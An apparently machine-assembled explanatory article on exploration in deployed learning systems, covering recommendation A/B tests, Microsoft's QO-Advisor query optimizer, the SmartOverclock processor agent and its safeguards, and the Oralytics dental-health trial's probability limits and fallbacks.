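Ordinary A/B tests, such as the first YouTube test, can miss the benefit of exploration because the platform exposes only one group of users to it but trains the models for both groups on the same pooled data. Suppose exploration directly reduces viewing time by 0.1%, but the data it produces improve the model enough to increase viewing time by 0.3%. Both groups get the better model, but only one loses viewing time to exploration, so the test shows a 0.1% loss even though the platform gains 0.2% compared with no exploration.

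*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds that a test group usually makes up only 1% to 5% of traffic, often too little to change the model at all. The researchers, from Google and Google DeepMind, ran their experiments on an unnamed short-form video platform with billions of users.

Like the second YouTube test, one of their experiments kept the two groups' training data separate. Thompson sampling ranked the exploring group's videos, using five versions of the ranking model to estimate uncertainty. The researchers then tested the resulting model and the control group's model on new sets of users without exploration, so any difference came from what the models had learned. Users of the model trained on exploration data were more satisfied, and the difference kept growing over three months, so a test of a week or two would have missed most of it.

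### Dividing the videos as well as the users

Exploration also changes which videos succeed, so separating the training data is not enough. If exploring users help a new video find its audience, the platform starts recommending it to the control group too. Su and colleagues therefore divided both users and videos, assigning 5% of each to an exploring arm and another 5% of each to a control arm. Users could see only the videos in their own arm. All of a creator's videos went to the same arm, so that a creator's success in one could not affect the other.

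Using equal percentages of users and videos kept the exploration per video close to what it would be after a full launch. If 5% of users had explored the full catalogue, each video would have received only about a twentieth of that amount.

The exploring arm reserved some places for new or little-watched videos similar to those the user had watched before. The usual ranking model ordered these videos, and the arm used neither epsilon-greedy nor softmax. Once a video received a set number of positive responses, it could no longer appear in the reserved places. The researchers counted only its successes after that point, so a video did not score well merely because exploration had shown it to users.

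| Positive responses after exploration | Period | Increase in videos passing this number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The reserved places thus helped some videos become very popular, rather than only spreading a few views over obscure ones. The short-term gap between the arms widened over time because creators in the exploring arm began making more videos that found an audience.

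These counts don't show that users were better off, since they may have watched newly discovered videos instead of others they would have liked as much. To test the link to satisfaction, Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week experiment that hid a random share of the catalogue from some users. Each user lost a different set of videos, and the system nominated extra candidates so that the ranking model still had as many to choose from. The number of satisfied daily users fell. The drop was larger when more videos were hidden, and it grew over the four weeks.

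Su and colleagues infer from this that a larger supply of discoverable videos would make users more satisfied. The inference is plausible but indirect, because hiding videos at random removes established favourites, while exploration adds little-known videos, and users may miss the favourites more than they enjoy the additions. They warn that the benefit may level off as the supply grows. They also give no figure for the viewing time lost to the reserved places, so the experiment does not show how many places would be worth reserving.

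In a further test that measured the effect on users directly, the researchers changed the ranking model to use Thompson sampling based on its estimate of uncertainty, which was higher for new and less popular videos. In the experiment that divided both users and videos, the number of videos passing 100 and 1,000 responses within a week rose by 5.3% and 5.7%, far less than with reserved places. But in an ordinary six-week A/B test, the number of satisfied daily users increased, even though the control group could share in the benefits. Users also responded positively to 1.25% more topics. Softmax on predicted scores ignores uncertainty, so it would not favour new videos in this way.

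## Microsoft's query optimizer: exploring before anything runs in production

Duolingo and YouTube could learn whether a message or a video worked only by showing it to someone. Microsoft found an easier way to get feedback for SCOPE, its internal system for processing very large datasets, which runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, a program that explores different ways to run a SCOPE job without affecting the job itself.

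### What a query optimizer decides

A database query specifies the result a user wants, and the query optimizer works out how to compute it. Its plan sets the order in which to combine tables, the method for each step and how much of the work to do in parallel. For example, an analyst may want all purchases by customers in one town. If the town has 500 customers, looking up each customer's purchases separately may be fastest. If it has five million, reading the whole purchase table once is probably much faster. The optimizer must choose a plan using estimates, before anyone has counted the customers.

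Every valid plan returns the same result, so a bad one can waste a great deal of computing time but doesn't give wrong answers. In *Still Asking*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) look back at their tests of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, with 113 queries about films. About 10% of the queries did not finish in a reasonable time because the optimizer had misjudged the sizes of intermediate results.

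SCOPE's optimizer has 256 rules for building plans. The default policy is the standard setting of these rules, and a hint changes the setting for a particular job. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) describes hints as a fairly safe way to intervene, because the ordinary optimizer still builds the plan. More than 60% of SCOPE jobs run the same script repeatedly on new data, so one good hint can save time on many later runs.

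*Bao* (2020) introduced a system that learns which hints to use by running queries with them and measuring the results. It chose among only 48 settings, while SCOPE's rules allow 2^256. Negi, Interlandi and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to SCOPE in *Steering Query Optimizers*. Their method drew 1,000 random settings for each job, recompiled the job with each one, and test-ran the ten most promising. This could shorten running times by 7–30% on average, but it took a lot of computation. Engineers also could hardly tell which change had caused a slowdown when a setting changed many rules at once.

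### From past jobs to an accepted hint

QO-Advisor changes at most one rule per job. Once a day, it takes the records of past jobs through six steps.

1. **Find the options.** The program switches off the rules that a job's plan uses, recompiles the job, and notes which other rules take their place. It repeats this until no new rules appear. On average, about ten rules can change the plan, so there are about 11 options, including no change.
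2. **Gather training data.** It picks an option uniformly at random and recompiles the job. This produces a new plan and an estimated cost without running the job. The reward is the default plan's estimated cost divided by the new plan's, capped at 2.
3. **Recommend.** The learned policy, which runs on Azure Personalizer, picks an option for the job. The program recompiles the job with that option and drops the new plan if its estimated cost is no better than the default's.
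4. **Test.** It runs some of the remaining jobs in a test environment, with and without the hint. It tests one job from each group with the same script, starting with the lowest estimated costs, until it has used up a fixed time budget.
5. **Validate.** A second model uses the test results to predict how the hint will change total processing time, which is the computing and data-transfer time added up over all the machines involved. The program accepts the hint only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.
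6. **Apply.** SCOPE uses the accepted hint the next time the recurring job arrives. All other jobs keep the default plan.

### Why the first choice can be entirely random

Step 2 is epsilon-greedy with ε = 1, and step 3 has no exploration. Yahoo had to put each visit in either the learning bucket or the deployment bucket, but QO-Advisor can compile the same job once for learning and once for deployment. This doubles the number of compilations, which Zhang and colleagues consider acceptable because compiling a job takes little compute compared with running it.

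The random data are also more useful. Each of the 11 options has a propensity of 1/11, so by the earlier formula, n records have an effective sample size of about 0.09n for any policy that picks one option per job. Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, it would be 0.018n for a policy that departs from the default on half of the jobs.

The program could also recompile each job with every option and keep the plan with the lowest estimate. That would take about ten recompilations for an average job and far more for some. Once the learned policy has enough training data, it needs only one recompilation per job.

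Choosing plans at random in production would take far more processing time, because a bad plan can take orders of magnitude longer than the default. Suppose one random plan in 100 takes 1,000 times as long and the others take as long as the default. At ε = 0.1, only one job in 1,000 would get a slow plan, but total processing time would double. The guarantee that epsilon-greedy keeps at least 1 − ε of the default's reward does not apply here, because a plan's running time has no upper limit.

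Zhang and colleagues saw the problem even in the test environment. In one experiment, they changed rules at random and stopped using estimated costs to decide which plans to test. The test runs, which normally finished within half a day, were still incomplete after three days.

### What the estimated cost misses

Estimated cost poorly predicts how fast a plan will run. Zhang and colleagues tested 950 jobs with rule changes that had lowered their estimated cost, and found no real correlation between the drop in estimated cost and the change in running time. Even among the jobs with large estimated improvements, more than 40% ran slower.

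The policy therefore learns which rules lower the estimate, even when the estimate is wrong. Microsoft keeps some rules off by default because they are experimental or very sensitive to estimates, and training on estimated cost may favour these rules. The test runs can catch these mistakes, but their results train only the validation model, so the policy may keep recommending changes that fail the test.

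The pipeline can't correct the opposite error, where a plan would run faster than the default but has a higher estimate. Step 3 drops that plan, so it is never tested. Filtering by estimate is good at removing disastrous plans, but it also removes some good ones.

### Savings that vanished a week later

A single test run can also mislead. When the researchers repeated their comparisons on recurring jobs a week later, more than 40% of the jobs that had improved in the first week did worse than the default. One job ran 25% faster with its hint in the first week but slower with it in the second.

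Part of this is probably chance. A hint with no effect would look harmful in the second week about half the time. If all the other hints reliably helped, a figure of 40% would mean that about 80% of the first week's apparent successes had no real effect. The data also change from week to week, so some hints may have worked at first and then stopped.

To measure the noise, Zhang and colleagues ran each job ten times with the default settings. Running time varied by more than 5% for over 90% of the jobs, and by more than 100% for a few. Total processing time was steadier, varying by more than 5% for fewer than half of the jobs, so they chose it as the measure to improve.

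Running every test many times would take too much computing time. The validation model instead relies on how much data the job reads and writes, which stays the same however busy the machines are. If a hint reduces these amounts, the saving is more likely to last. The researchers checked the model on 150 jobs from a later day. Of the jobs with a predicted saving of at least 10%, 85% saved that much and 91% saved something. A stricter threshold would let through fewer harmful hints but would also reject more useful ones.

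### Savings and worst cases

In the main test, 70 jobs from one day matched an accepted hint. The researchers ran these jobs in the test environment and compared them with the default plans.

| Measure | Change in total | Best job | Worst job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing time | −14.3% | almost −50% | +15% |
| Running time | −8.9% | about −90% | about +45% |
| Containers used (units of computing capacity) | −52.8% | more than −60% | +10% |

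About 20% of the jobs ran slower. The worst increase in processing time was 15%, compared with 100% in the team's earlier work with random rule changes and no validation. The test covered only 70 jobs, so it is weak evidence about the worst case among many thousands.

The total saving is also smaller than it appears from the table, because Zhang and colleagues expect only about 5% of a workload's distinct jobs to match a hint. If those jobs are of typical size, a 14.3% saving on them reduces the workload's processing time by about 0.7%. Leis and colleagues write that Microsoft reported limited production gains from an approach like Bao's, partly because measurements were noisy and expensive, but they do not name QO-Advisor.

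The researchers also checked whether the learned policy helped, since the later steps might have removed bad choices no matter how they were made. They recompiled about 3,550 jobs twice, once with a random rule change and once with the policy's choice.

| Result of recompiling | Random choice | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower estimated cost | 10.6% | 34.5% |
| Same estimated cost | 35.4% | 32.1% |
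| Higher estimated cost | 36.0% | 19.5% |
| Job did not compile | 18.0% | 13.9% |

The learned policy found about three times as many plans worth testing as random selection did, for the same number of recompilations. The total estimated cost of its plans was less than a hundredth of the total for the random plans. A few random plans with extremely high estimated costs, which step 3 would have dropped, probably explain most of that difference. The comparison does not show whether the policy's plans run faster than random plans that pass the same checks.

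Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for this workload in November 2021. The fallback to the default plan protects jobs whose hints fail a check, but an accepted hint can still become harmful as the data change. Zhang and colleagues left detecting such problems in production to future work. In *Towards Building Autonomous Data Services on Azure*, Zhu, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) argue that even well-tested systems need continuous monitoring and a fast way to undo changes. Tian (2025) writes in *Query Optimization in the Wild* that Microsoft's SQL Server database can detect when a query has become slower and return to the last plan known to work well. A QO-Advisor hint should be easy to undo because it changes only one rule.

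### When a good average hides a bad tail

Tian also points out that a few slower queries can prevent the adoption of a new optimizer, however much it improves average performance. Zhang and colleagues warn that the SCOPE team could struggle to handle the complaints if even 1% of jobs slowed down.

A learner that maximises average reward can overlook such cases. In QO-Advisor, the reward is 1 if the estimated cost stays the same and 2 if it halves. It falls to 0.1 if the estimated cost rises tenfold and to 0.001 if it rises 1,000-fold, so these two outcomes differ little in reward. Suppose a rule change halves the estimated cost for 60% of similar jobs and multiplies it by 1,000 for the rest. Its average reward is 1.2, so it looks better than making no change. Recompiling exposes the bad cases before they can do harm, but a system that ran its choices directly would lack that protection.

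Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang (2022), in *Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits*, change what the learner predicts. A standard learner minimises squared error, which leads it to predict the average reward. Theirs minimises a lopsided version called expectile loss. For a predicted reward m and an observed reward r, the loss is

(1 − q)·(m − r)² if r is below m, and q·(r − m)² otherwise.

At q = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and the best prediction is the average. At q = 0.2, an error counts four times as much when the result is worse than predicted, so an action with occasional very bad results gets a much lower score.

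For example, hint A might always save 10% of a job's running time. Hint B saves 30% on nine runs out of ten, but on the tenth the job takes 2.5 times as long. B saves 12% on average, so a standard learner would choose it. At q = 0.2, A still scores 10%, while B scores about −25%. The learner compares hints separately for each context, so large savings on one customer's jobs cannot lead it to choose a risky hint for another's.

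The method still explores. Each option other than the one with the best score gets the probability

p(a) = 1 / (K + 4θγ·g)

and the best one gets the rest. Here K is the number of options, g is the gap between the option's score and the best score, γ is a constant that sets how strongly the learner favours high scores, and θ is the smaller of q and 1 − q. With four options, γ = 100 and a gap of 0.1, the probability is about 4% at q = 0.5 and 8% at q = 0.2. For the same γ and the same gap, a more cautious objective therefore leads to more exploration. It steers the learner away from risky options only after some jobs have revealed the risk, and it doesn't cap the cumulative loss against the default policy.

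Farsang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 48,681 SCOPE records, each showing how several settings performed compared with the default. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.2 more than halved the average slowdown among queries that got worse, while the overall improvement stayed almost the same. That average measures how bad the slowdowns were but not how many queries had one.

Caution reduced performance more in some of their other simulations. When the learner chose how many bicycles to stock in Chicago, lowering q to 0.2 reduced profit by about 40%. Extreme caution did not help with SCOPE either, since for every q below 0.0001, another value of q gave both a larger improvement and smaller slowdowns.

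## A processor-speed controller: random trials with an automatic return to normal speed

QO-Advisor can test a new plan before a job runs in production. A program that controls a server's processor speed has no time for such tests, because the best speed depends on what the server is doing at that moment. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes one such program for Azure's servers, SmartOverclock. Each second it chooses a processor frequency, following its learned policy 90% of the time and picking at random the other 10%.

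Overclocking runs a processor above its normal speed. It speeds up programs that keep the processor busy, but it uses much more power and can shorten the processor's life. A program that mostly waits for a disk gains almost nothing from it. SmartOverclock tries to learn when the extra speed is worth the power, and its trusted default is normal speed.

SOL is a framework for building agents, the small programs that manage a server while customers' virtual machines run on it. Azure had 77 of these agents, and Wang and colleagues estimated that 35% of them could benefit from learning on the server, though none in production learned this way at the time. The researchers tested SmartOverclock on a single server and do not report a deployment across Azure. Two years later, Soni, Das and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Intelligent Overclocking for Improved Cloud Efficiency* that they were still exploring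 reinforcement learning for overclocking at Microsoft and planned to train it on logged data.

### How SmartOverclock learns

SmartOverclock uses Q-learning, a method for problems where an action can affect later conditions as well as the immediate reward. The agent keeps a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Here the actions are frequencies, and the agent works out the state from the current frequency and the number of instructions the processor executes per second. After each second, it updates the value of the frequency it used:

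Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η·[r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the weight on future rewards, and η sets the size of the update. If the old value is 0.50, η is 0.1, and the reward plus the weighted future value is 0.80, the new value is 0.53. The learned policy picks the frequency with the highest value in the current state.

The standard proof that these values become correct assumes that the system keeps trying every action in every state, which is one reason for the random trials. The test server had three frequencies. If the random draw is uniform, the agent tries each of the two that the policy does not pick with probability 0.033, or about once every 30 seconds. After a minute, there is about a 13% chance that it has not tried a particular one of them.

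### Why instructions per second can mislead

The agent can't access data inside customers' virtual machines, so it can't measure how quickly a customer's website responds. Its reward is based instead on instructions per second, on the assumption that a workload benefits from overclocking if a higher frequency raises this number. The reward presumably also includes a penalty for higher frequencies, since otherwise the smallest gain would justify the highest frequency.

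A processor can execute more instructions without getting more work done. A program that needs data another program has locked may check the lock repeatedly in a loop. A faster processor checks more often, which raises the reward even though the program makes no progress. In *IPC Considered Harmful for Multiprocessor Workloads* (2006), Alameldeen and Wood found that a larger cache on a simulated eight-processor machine improved one program's performance by 13% while its instructions per clock cycle fell by 28%. They changed the hardware's design and not its frequency, so these figures do not carry over to overclocking, but waiting loops could distort SmartOverclock's reward in the same way.

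A workload may also run faster without the customer needing the extra speed. In *SmartOClock*, a paper on a later Microsoft overclocking system, Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues (2024) tested eight parts of a social-network application. Some met their response-time targets even when the processor was fairly busy, while others missed them at low utilisation. The system therefore lets customers' applications signal when they need more speed. Wang and colleagues accept that instructions per second is an imperfect measure, but say it works well for most optimised workloads.

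An operator who can see the workload can measure useful output directly. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a controller that slows graphics processors while they train language models. It compares lower speeds with the normal speed controller in short trials. Among the settings that save energy and keep at least 98% of normal throughput, it chooses the one that uses the least energy per valid training token. If no setting qualifies, the normal controller remains available. Throughput can still fall below 98% during a trial, because the limit applies only to the settings the controller keeps.

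### Five safeguards

SmartOverclock has five safeguards, which act at different points.

1. The agent discards implausible readings. The number of instructions per second cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed the top frequency times the most instructions the processor can complete in one cycle.
2. It compares the reward it received while overclocking with the reward it would expect at normal speed. If the average difference over the last ten seconds is too low, it stops using the learned policy's choices.
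3. It waits at most five seconds for a fresh prediction, then sets the processor to normal speed.
4. It watches a separate measure of processor activity and restores normal speed if activity stays low.
5. Operators can call a cleanup function at any time, which ends the agent and restores normal speed. This works even if the agent has crashed or stopped responding, and the operators need not know how it was built.

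The third safeguard works because SOL runs learning and acting in separate loops. Agents have lower priority than customers' workloads, so a busy server can delay the learning loop without warning. The acting loop needs far less computation and can still return the processor to normal speed. Each prediction also has an expiry time, so the agent does not act on one that arrives too late.

### Changing the default while the trials continue

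The second safeguard changes only the default in the epsilon-greedy rule. After a failed check, the agent sets normal speed instead of following the learned policy, but it still picks a random frequency 10% of the time. The table shows the probabilities if a faulty policy always picks the highest frequency.

| Frequency | Faulty policy in control | After the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GHz (normal speed) | 0.033 | 0.933 |
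| 1.9 GHz | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 2.3 GHz | 0.933 | 0.033 |

Each of the higher frequencies still gets about 120 trials an hour, and the agent keeps updating its values from the results. If the fault was temporary, the values can recover and the learned policy can take over again.

Recovery is probably slower than detection. A faulty policy that overclocks in almost every second produces ten comparisons in just over ten seconds. After the fallback, the agent overclocks in only about one second in 15, so ten comparisons take about two and a half minutes.

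The check relies on SmartOverclock's own estimate of the reward at normal speed, whereas MSN's live comparison of policies used recorded rewards and propensities. While a faulty policy keeps choosing 2.3 GHz, the agent tries normal speed only about twice a minute, so this estimate may be out of date when the check is needed.

Another SOL agent, SmartMemory, uses random trials to make a more reliable comparison. It decides which data can move from fast memory to slower, cheaper memory. It scans each region of memory to see how often programs use it, but frequent scans slow those programs down, so the agent uses Thompson sampling to choose a scanning rate for each region. It also scans a random 10% of regions at the maximum rate to measure how much activity the chosen rates would have missed. Azure's ten-minute wait similarly revealed the outcome of every shorter wait. If the chosen rates miss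 more than 25% of the activity, the agent switches to a cautious rule that treats only the least-used 5% of regions as candidates for slower memory. On a deliberately difficult workload, SmartMemory met its target for the use of fast memory 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with them.

### When the trials stop too

SmartOverclock's fourth safeguard halts the agent's actions altogether, including the random trials. It uses the share of clock cycles in which the processor is actually working:

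α = (unhalted cycles − stalled cycles) / total cycles

A processor is halted when it is idle and stalled when it is waiting, for example for data from memory. If the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds falls below a threshold, the agent restores all cores to normal speed. SOL then pauses the acting loop until activity rises again.

Using the 90th percentile makes this safeguard slow to start and quick to end. If a busy server suddenly becomes idle, the percentile stays high until about 90 of the last 100 seconds have been idle. Once work resumes, about ten busy seconds raise it again.

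The agent can resume without random trials because it can measure activity at normal speed. The check on the learned policy cannot work this way, because the agent has to overclock to find out whether overclocking is worthwhile. A designer can therefore stop exploration during a fallback if the signal for ending the fallback does not depend on exploration.

The activity measure does not depend on the learned policy, but it shares some weaknesses with the reward because both come from the processor's counters. A program checking a lock in a tight loop can look active and execute many instructions, so it could pass both checks.

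### Performance and injected faults

For the experiments, Wang and colleagues set normal speed at 1.5 GHz and let the agent choose 1.9 or 2.3 GHz instead. The processor could run at up to 2.6 GHz, so the tests imitated overclocking within its limits and did not measure wear. They used three workloads:

- Synthetic receives a batch of heavy computation every 100 seconds and is idle once it has finished.
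- ObjectStore is a busy data store that always benefits from a higher frequency.
- DiskSpeed is limited by the disk and does not benefit.

The agent improved performance by up to 41% and used up to 2.25 times less power than constant overclocking. The 41% must be relative to normal speed, because constant overclocking was faster than the agent on workloads limited by the processor. On Synthetic, running constantly at 2.3 GHz was 13% faster but used twice as much power.

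Wang and colleagues attribute the agent's lower speed to exploration and to the time it needs to learn that a workload has changed. Exploration probably explains only a small part of the difference. If the policy always chose 2.3 GHz while a batch was running, the random trials would reduce the average frequency to 2.26 GHz, a loss of less than 2%.

The researchers then introduced faults and compared the results with and without the relevant safeguard.

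| Fault | Workload | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings are out of range | Synthetic | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Policy always picks 2.3 GHz | DiskSpeed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Predictions stop for 30 seconds as a batch ends | Synthetic | 36% more power | 3% more power |

A small share of bad readings can do so much damage partly because the agent reads the counters ten times a second. If 5% of readings are bad, about 40% of seconds contain at least one. The bad readings in this test were all outside the permitted range, so the safeguard could catch them all. It would not catch wrong readings within that range.

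The faulty policy did no visible harm on ObjectStore because that workload benefits from constant overclocking. A check on results cannot detect such a fault until the workload changes and the extra speed stops being useful.

### What a small epsilon does not limit

The DiskSpeed test makes it possible to separate the extra power used by exploration from that used by a bad policy. The increases of 268% and 18% are relative to the same agent with a correct policy, which presumably also made random trials. If power use at 1.9 GHz is halfway between that at the other two frequencies, these figures imply that the trials add about 17% to the power use of a workload that never benefits from higher speeds, and that the faulty policy, left in control, raises it to more than four times the level at normal speed.

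Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut the loss from the trials to less than 2%. But a faulty policy would then control 99% of decisions instead of 90%, so the loss it causes would be slightly higher. After a fallback, the agent would also try each higher frequency only once every five minutes, which would delay its recovery. The second safeguard limits the loss from a faulty policy by limiting how long it stays in control. On the same assumptions, the faulty policy would account for the remaining 18% if it had been in control for about 7% of the test.

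Exploration also wears the processor, which none of the automatic checks measures. On a workload that never benefits from overclocking, the trials still overclock the processor about 6.7% of the time. Stojkovic and colleagues give 10% of the time as an example of how much a processor can be overclocked and still last its planned life. The trials alone could use two-thirds of that allowance, although those at the middle frequency should cause less wear.

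### Servers that share a power limit

Wang and colleagues tested a single server because the agents on different servers work independently. However, the servers in a rack share a power limit. When their total power use gets too close to it, the datacentre slows processors to reduce power (power capping), which can cancel the benefit of overclocking. Changes in power use from random trials would partly average out across many servers, but the learned policies might all choose high frequencies during the same busy hours.

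SmartOverclock's safeguards cannot detect this because each agent checks only its own server. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that SOL's checks cannot cover goals that several agents affect together, because each check belongs to a single agent, and that developers still have to do much of the work of writing them. They propose rules for the whole operating system that could replace any misbehaving learned policy with a known safe one. A rack's power limit would need a check at a level above the operating system.

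SmartOClock has such a check. It gives each server a power budget based on past use. A server that needs more power can explore beyond its budget in small steps, for example 20 watts at a time. If no warning arrives from the rack within about 30 seconds, the server takes another step. After a warning, it goes back one step and waits longer before trying again. After a power-capping event, it returns to its original budget. Stojkovic and colleagues simulated SmartOClock with records from Microsoft's datacentres. The results below are for the clusters with the highest power use.

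| Method | Power-capping events (ideal central controller = 1) | Successful overclocking requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grant every request | 118.6 | 55% |
| Stay within the assigned budget | 5.5 | 72% |
| Explore, and return to the budget only after capping | 27.4 | 81% |
| Explore, with early warnings (SmartOClock) | 6.3 | 89% |

Exploration raised the share of successful requests from 72% to 89% with little extra capping, but only when servers received warnings in time. Returning to the original budget after a capping event protected the rack much less, because the rack had reached its limit by then. Microsoft has built a cluster of 56 overclockable servers for experiments with production workloads, but power was not yet coordinated across the cluster when Stojkovic and colleagues wrote.

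## The Oralytics health trial: limits on probabilities and a planned fallback

In the Oralytics trial, an algorithm made random choices about people's health care. Twice a day, it decided whether to send each participant a prompt about brushing their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked in practice. The trial enrolled 79 people from UCLA dental clinics in Los Angeles and ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each person took part for 70 days, so the algorithm made 140 decisions per participant.

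Participants received an electric toothbrush with sensors and installed the Oralytics app. One hour before their usual morning and evening brushing times, the app either showed a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing, or did nothing.

*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward as brushing quality minus any penalties for frequent prompts. Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. If the app sent a prompt, the algorithm subtracts one penalty when the participant has had prompts at more than about 80% of recent decisions, and another when the participant already brushes well and has had them at more than about half. The penalties stand in for people's tendency to stop responding to prompts they see too often, a delayed effect that a contextual bandit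 ignores.

### From an estimated benefit to a probability

The algorithm makes each decision in five steps.

1. It collects the context: morning or evening, brushing quality over the past week, the share of recent decisions that led to a prompt, and whether the participant opened the app the day before.
2. A linear model estimates the benefit x, the number of seconds a prompt would add to the reward. The estimate is a normal distribution, which is wide when the model has little relevant data.
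3. An S-shaped function turns each possible benefit into a probability: ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + c·exp(−b·x)).
4. The algorithm averages ρ(x) over the distribution of x. The result, π, always lies between 0.2 and 0.8.
5. It sends a prompt with probability π and records π as the propensity.

All participants share one model, which the algorithm updates every Sunday. The constant b, which sets the steepness of the curve, is 0.515. Trella and colleagues give c as 3 and the probability at zero benefit as 0.3, but the formula gives 0.35 when c is 3 and 0.3 when c is 5. With c = 3, the algorithm sends a prompt with probability 0.69 if the benefit is known to be 5 seconds, and 0.79 if it is known to be 10 seconds.

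Uncertainty moves these probabilities towards the middle. The model's starting beliefs came from a pilot study with nine people. On a new participant's first morning, they give an estimated benefit of zero with a standard deviation of about 51 seconds, so π is about 0.49. If later data change the estimate to 5 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, π rises to 0.66.

### Softmax's temperature and epsilon's floor

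With two actions, softmax depends only on the difference x between their scores, and it sends a prompt with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·x)). The fraction in the Oralytics formula is the same expression with λ = b, except that c adds ln(c)/b, or about 2.1 seconds, to the score for "no prompt". The temperature is 1/b, about 1.9 seconds.

The limits come from mixing softmax with uniform choice, the repair described in the first section. With K = 2 and ε = 0.4, the formula ε/K + (1 − ε)·softmax becomes 0.2 + 0.6·softmax, which is the Oralytics curve. By this measure, Oralytics explored more than MSN did at ε = 0.33. Because Oralytics had only two actions, its smallest propensity was 0.2, compared with 0.0165 for MSN.

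Oralytics uses a form of Thompson sampling, not plain softmax or epsilon-greedy. Softmax would apply the curve to a single predicted benefit, while Oralytics averages the curve over the model's posterior distribution for the benefit. Classical Thompson sampling averages a step function instead, so π is the probability that the prompt helps. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes an earlier version of the algorithm, which used that rule and kept π between 0.1 and 0.9.

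The smooth curve makes the probabilities easier to reproduce. Suppose prompts have no effect, and two repetitions of the trial estimate the benefit at +1.5 and −1.5 seconds, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. A step between the same limits would give prompt probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, while the smooth curve gives 0.46 and 0.29. As data accumulate, the smooth curve's probabilities would both settle near 0.35, but the step's could stay far apart by chance. Reproducibility matters for the statistics because all participants share one model, so a chance error in it affects everyone's treatment.

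### What the limits are worth, and what they cost

The limits ensure that the algorithm keeps receiving results from both actions, so it can correct an early mistake. They also help the researchers who analyse the trial afterwards. These researchers mainly want to know how much sending a prompt changes the next brushing session, and they need enough decisions of each kind to find out.

If n decisions all have prompt probability π and the noise has variance σ², the estimated difference has variance σ²/(n·π·(1 − π)). In the pilot data, σ² was 3,878, a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. The table shows the resulting standard errors in seconds, which are optimistic because the formula assumes that decisions are independent.

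| Probability of a prompt | One participant, 140 decisions | 72 participants, 10,080 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 17.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 52.9 | 6.2 |

Even with a coin toss at every decision, one person's data would not be enough to reliably detect a 10-second benefit, so the team pooled everyone's data. With 72 people, the limits of 0.2 and 0.8 reduce precision only slightly compared with a coin toss. Without limits, an algorithm that strongly favoured one option could move towards the bottom row, and the trial might end without a usable answer to its main question.

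If a prompt adds 10 seconds of good brushing for a participant, the upper limit withholds it at about 28 of the 140 decisions, for an average loss of 2 seconds per decision. Brushing quality in the trial averaged about 69 seconds, counting missed sessions as zero, so the loss is around 3%. A participant who only finds prompts annoying still gets about 28 of them in ten weeks because of the lower limit. Neither loss shrinks as the algorithm learns. Limits of 0.1 and 0.9 would halve both, but the researchers would need about 1.8 times as many decisions for the same precision.

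The steepness mattered much less. Trella and colleagues simulated 12 variants of the trial with b = 0.515 and with a curve ten times as steep. For the pooled algorithm with weekly updates, average brushing quality under the two curves never differed by more than 0.26 seconds. The difference was probably small because uncertainty about the benefit was so much larger than the 1.9-second temperature that either curve behaved almost like a step. The team chose the gentler curve.

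### Fallbacks written before the trial

Oralytics had no action that was known to be safe for everyone, unlike SmartOverclock, which could return a processor to normal speed when a check failed. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues point out that too many prompts can burden people until they drop out, while too few deprive them of the treatment. The fallback therefore had to keep sending some prompts.

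The team also had to plan the fallback before the trial started. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the work, requires researchers to register a trial in advance, and improvised changes to the algorithm would make it hard to say what the trial had tested. The team specified three procedures.

- If the phone cannot get a new schedule, the app follows the last one it received. Each morning the system draws up decisions for the rest of the participant's time in the trial. It uses current data for the first day and partly outdated data for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, it sends each prompt with probability 0.5.
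- If the system cannot construct a schedule, it makes one in which every prompt has probability 0.5.
- If data are missing or malformed, the system stores the record but leaves it out of the model's updates.

The second procedure explores more than the policy it replaces. A participant who gains 10 seconds from each prompt would lose 5 seconds per decision instead of 2, but the procedure produces the most informative records in the table above. The first procedure also produces usable data if analysts use the propensity from the schedule the phone actually followed.

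### Faults during the trial

All three procedures came into use.

| Fault | Dates | Participants affected | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's service went down | 16–17 November 2023, 24–25 January 2024 | 23 a day in November, 24 a day in January | Last schedule on the phone |
| Service could not read its database | 30 October and 17 November 2023, 21 February 2024 | 1, 1 and 5 | Schedule with probability 0.5 |
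| App-use data did not arrive | 25–30 November and 15–16 December 2023 | 1 a day | Record left out of updates |

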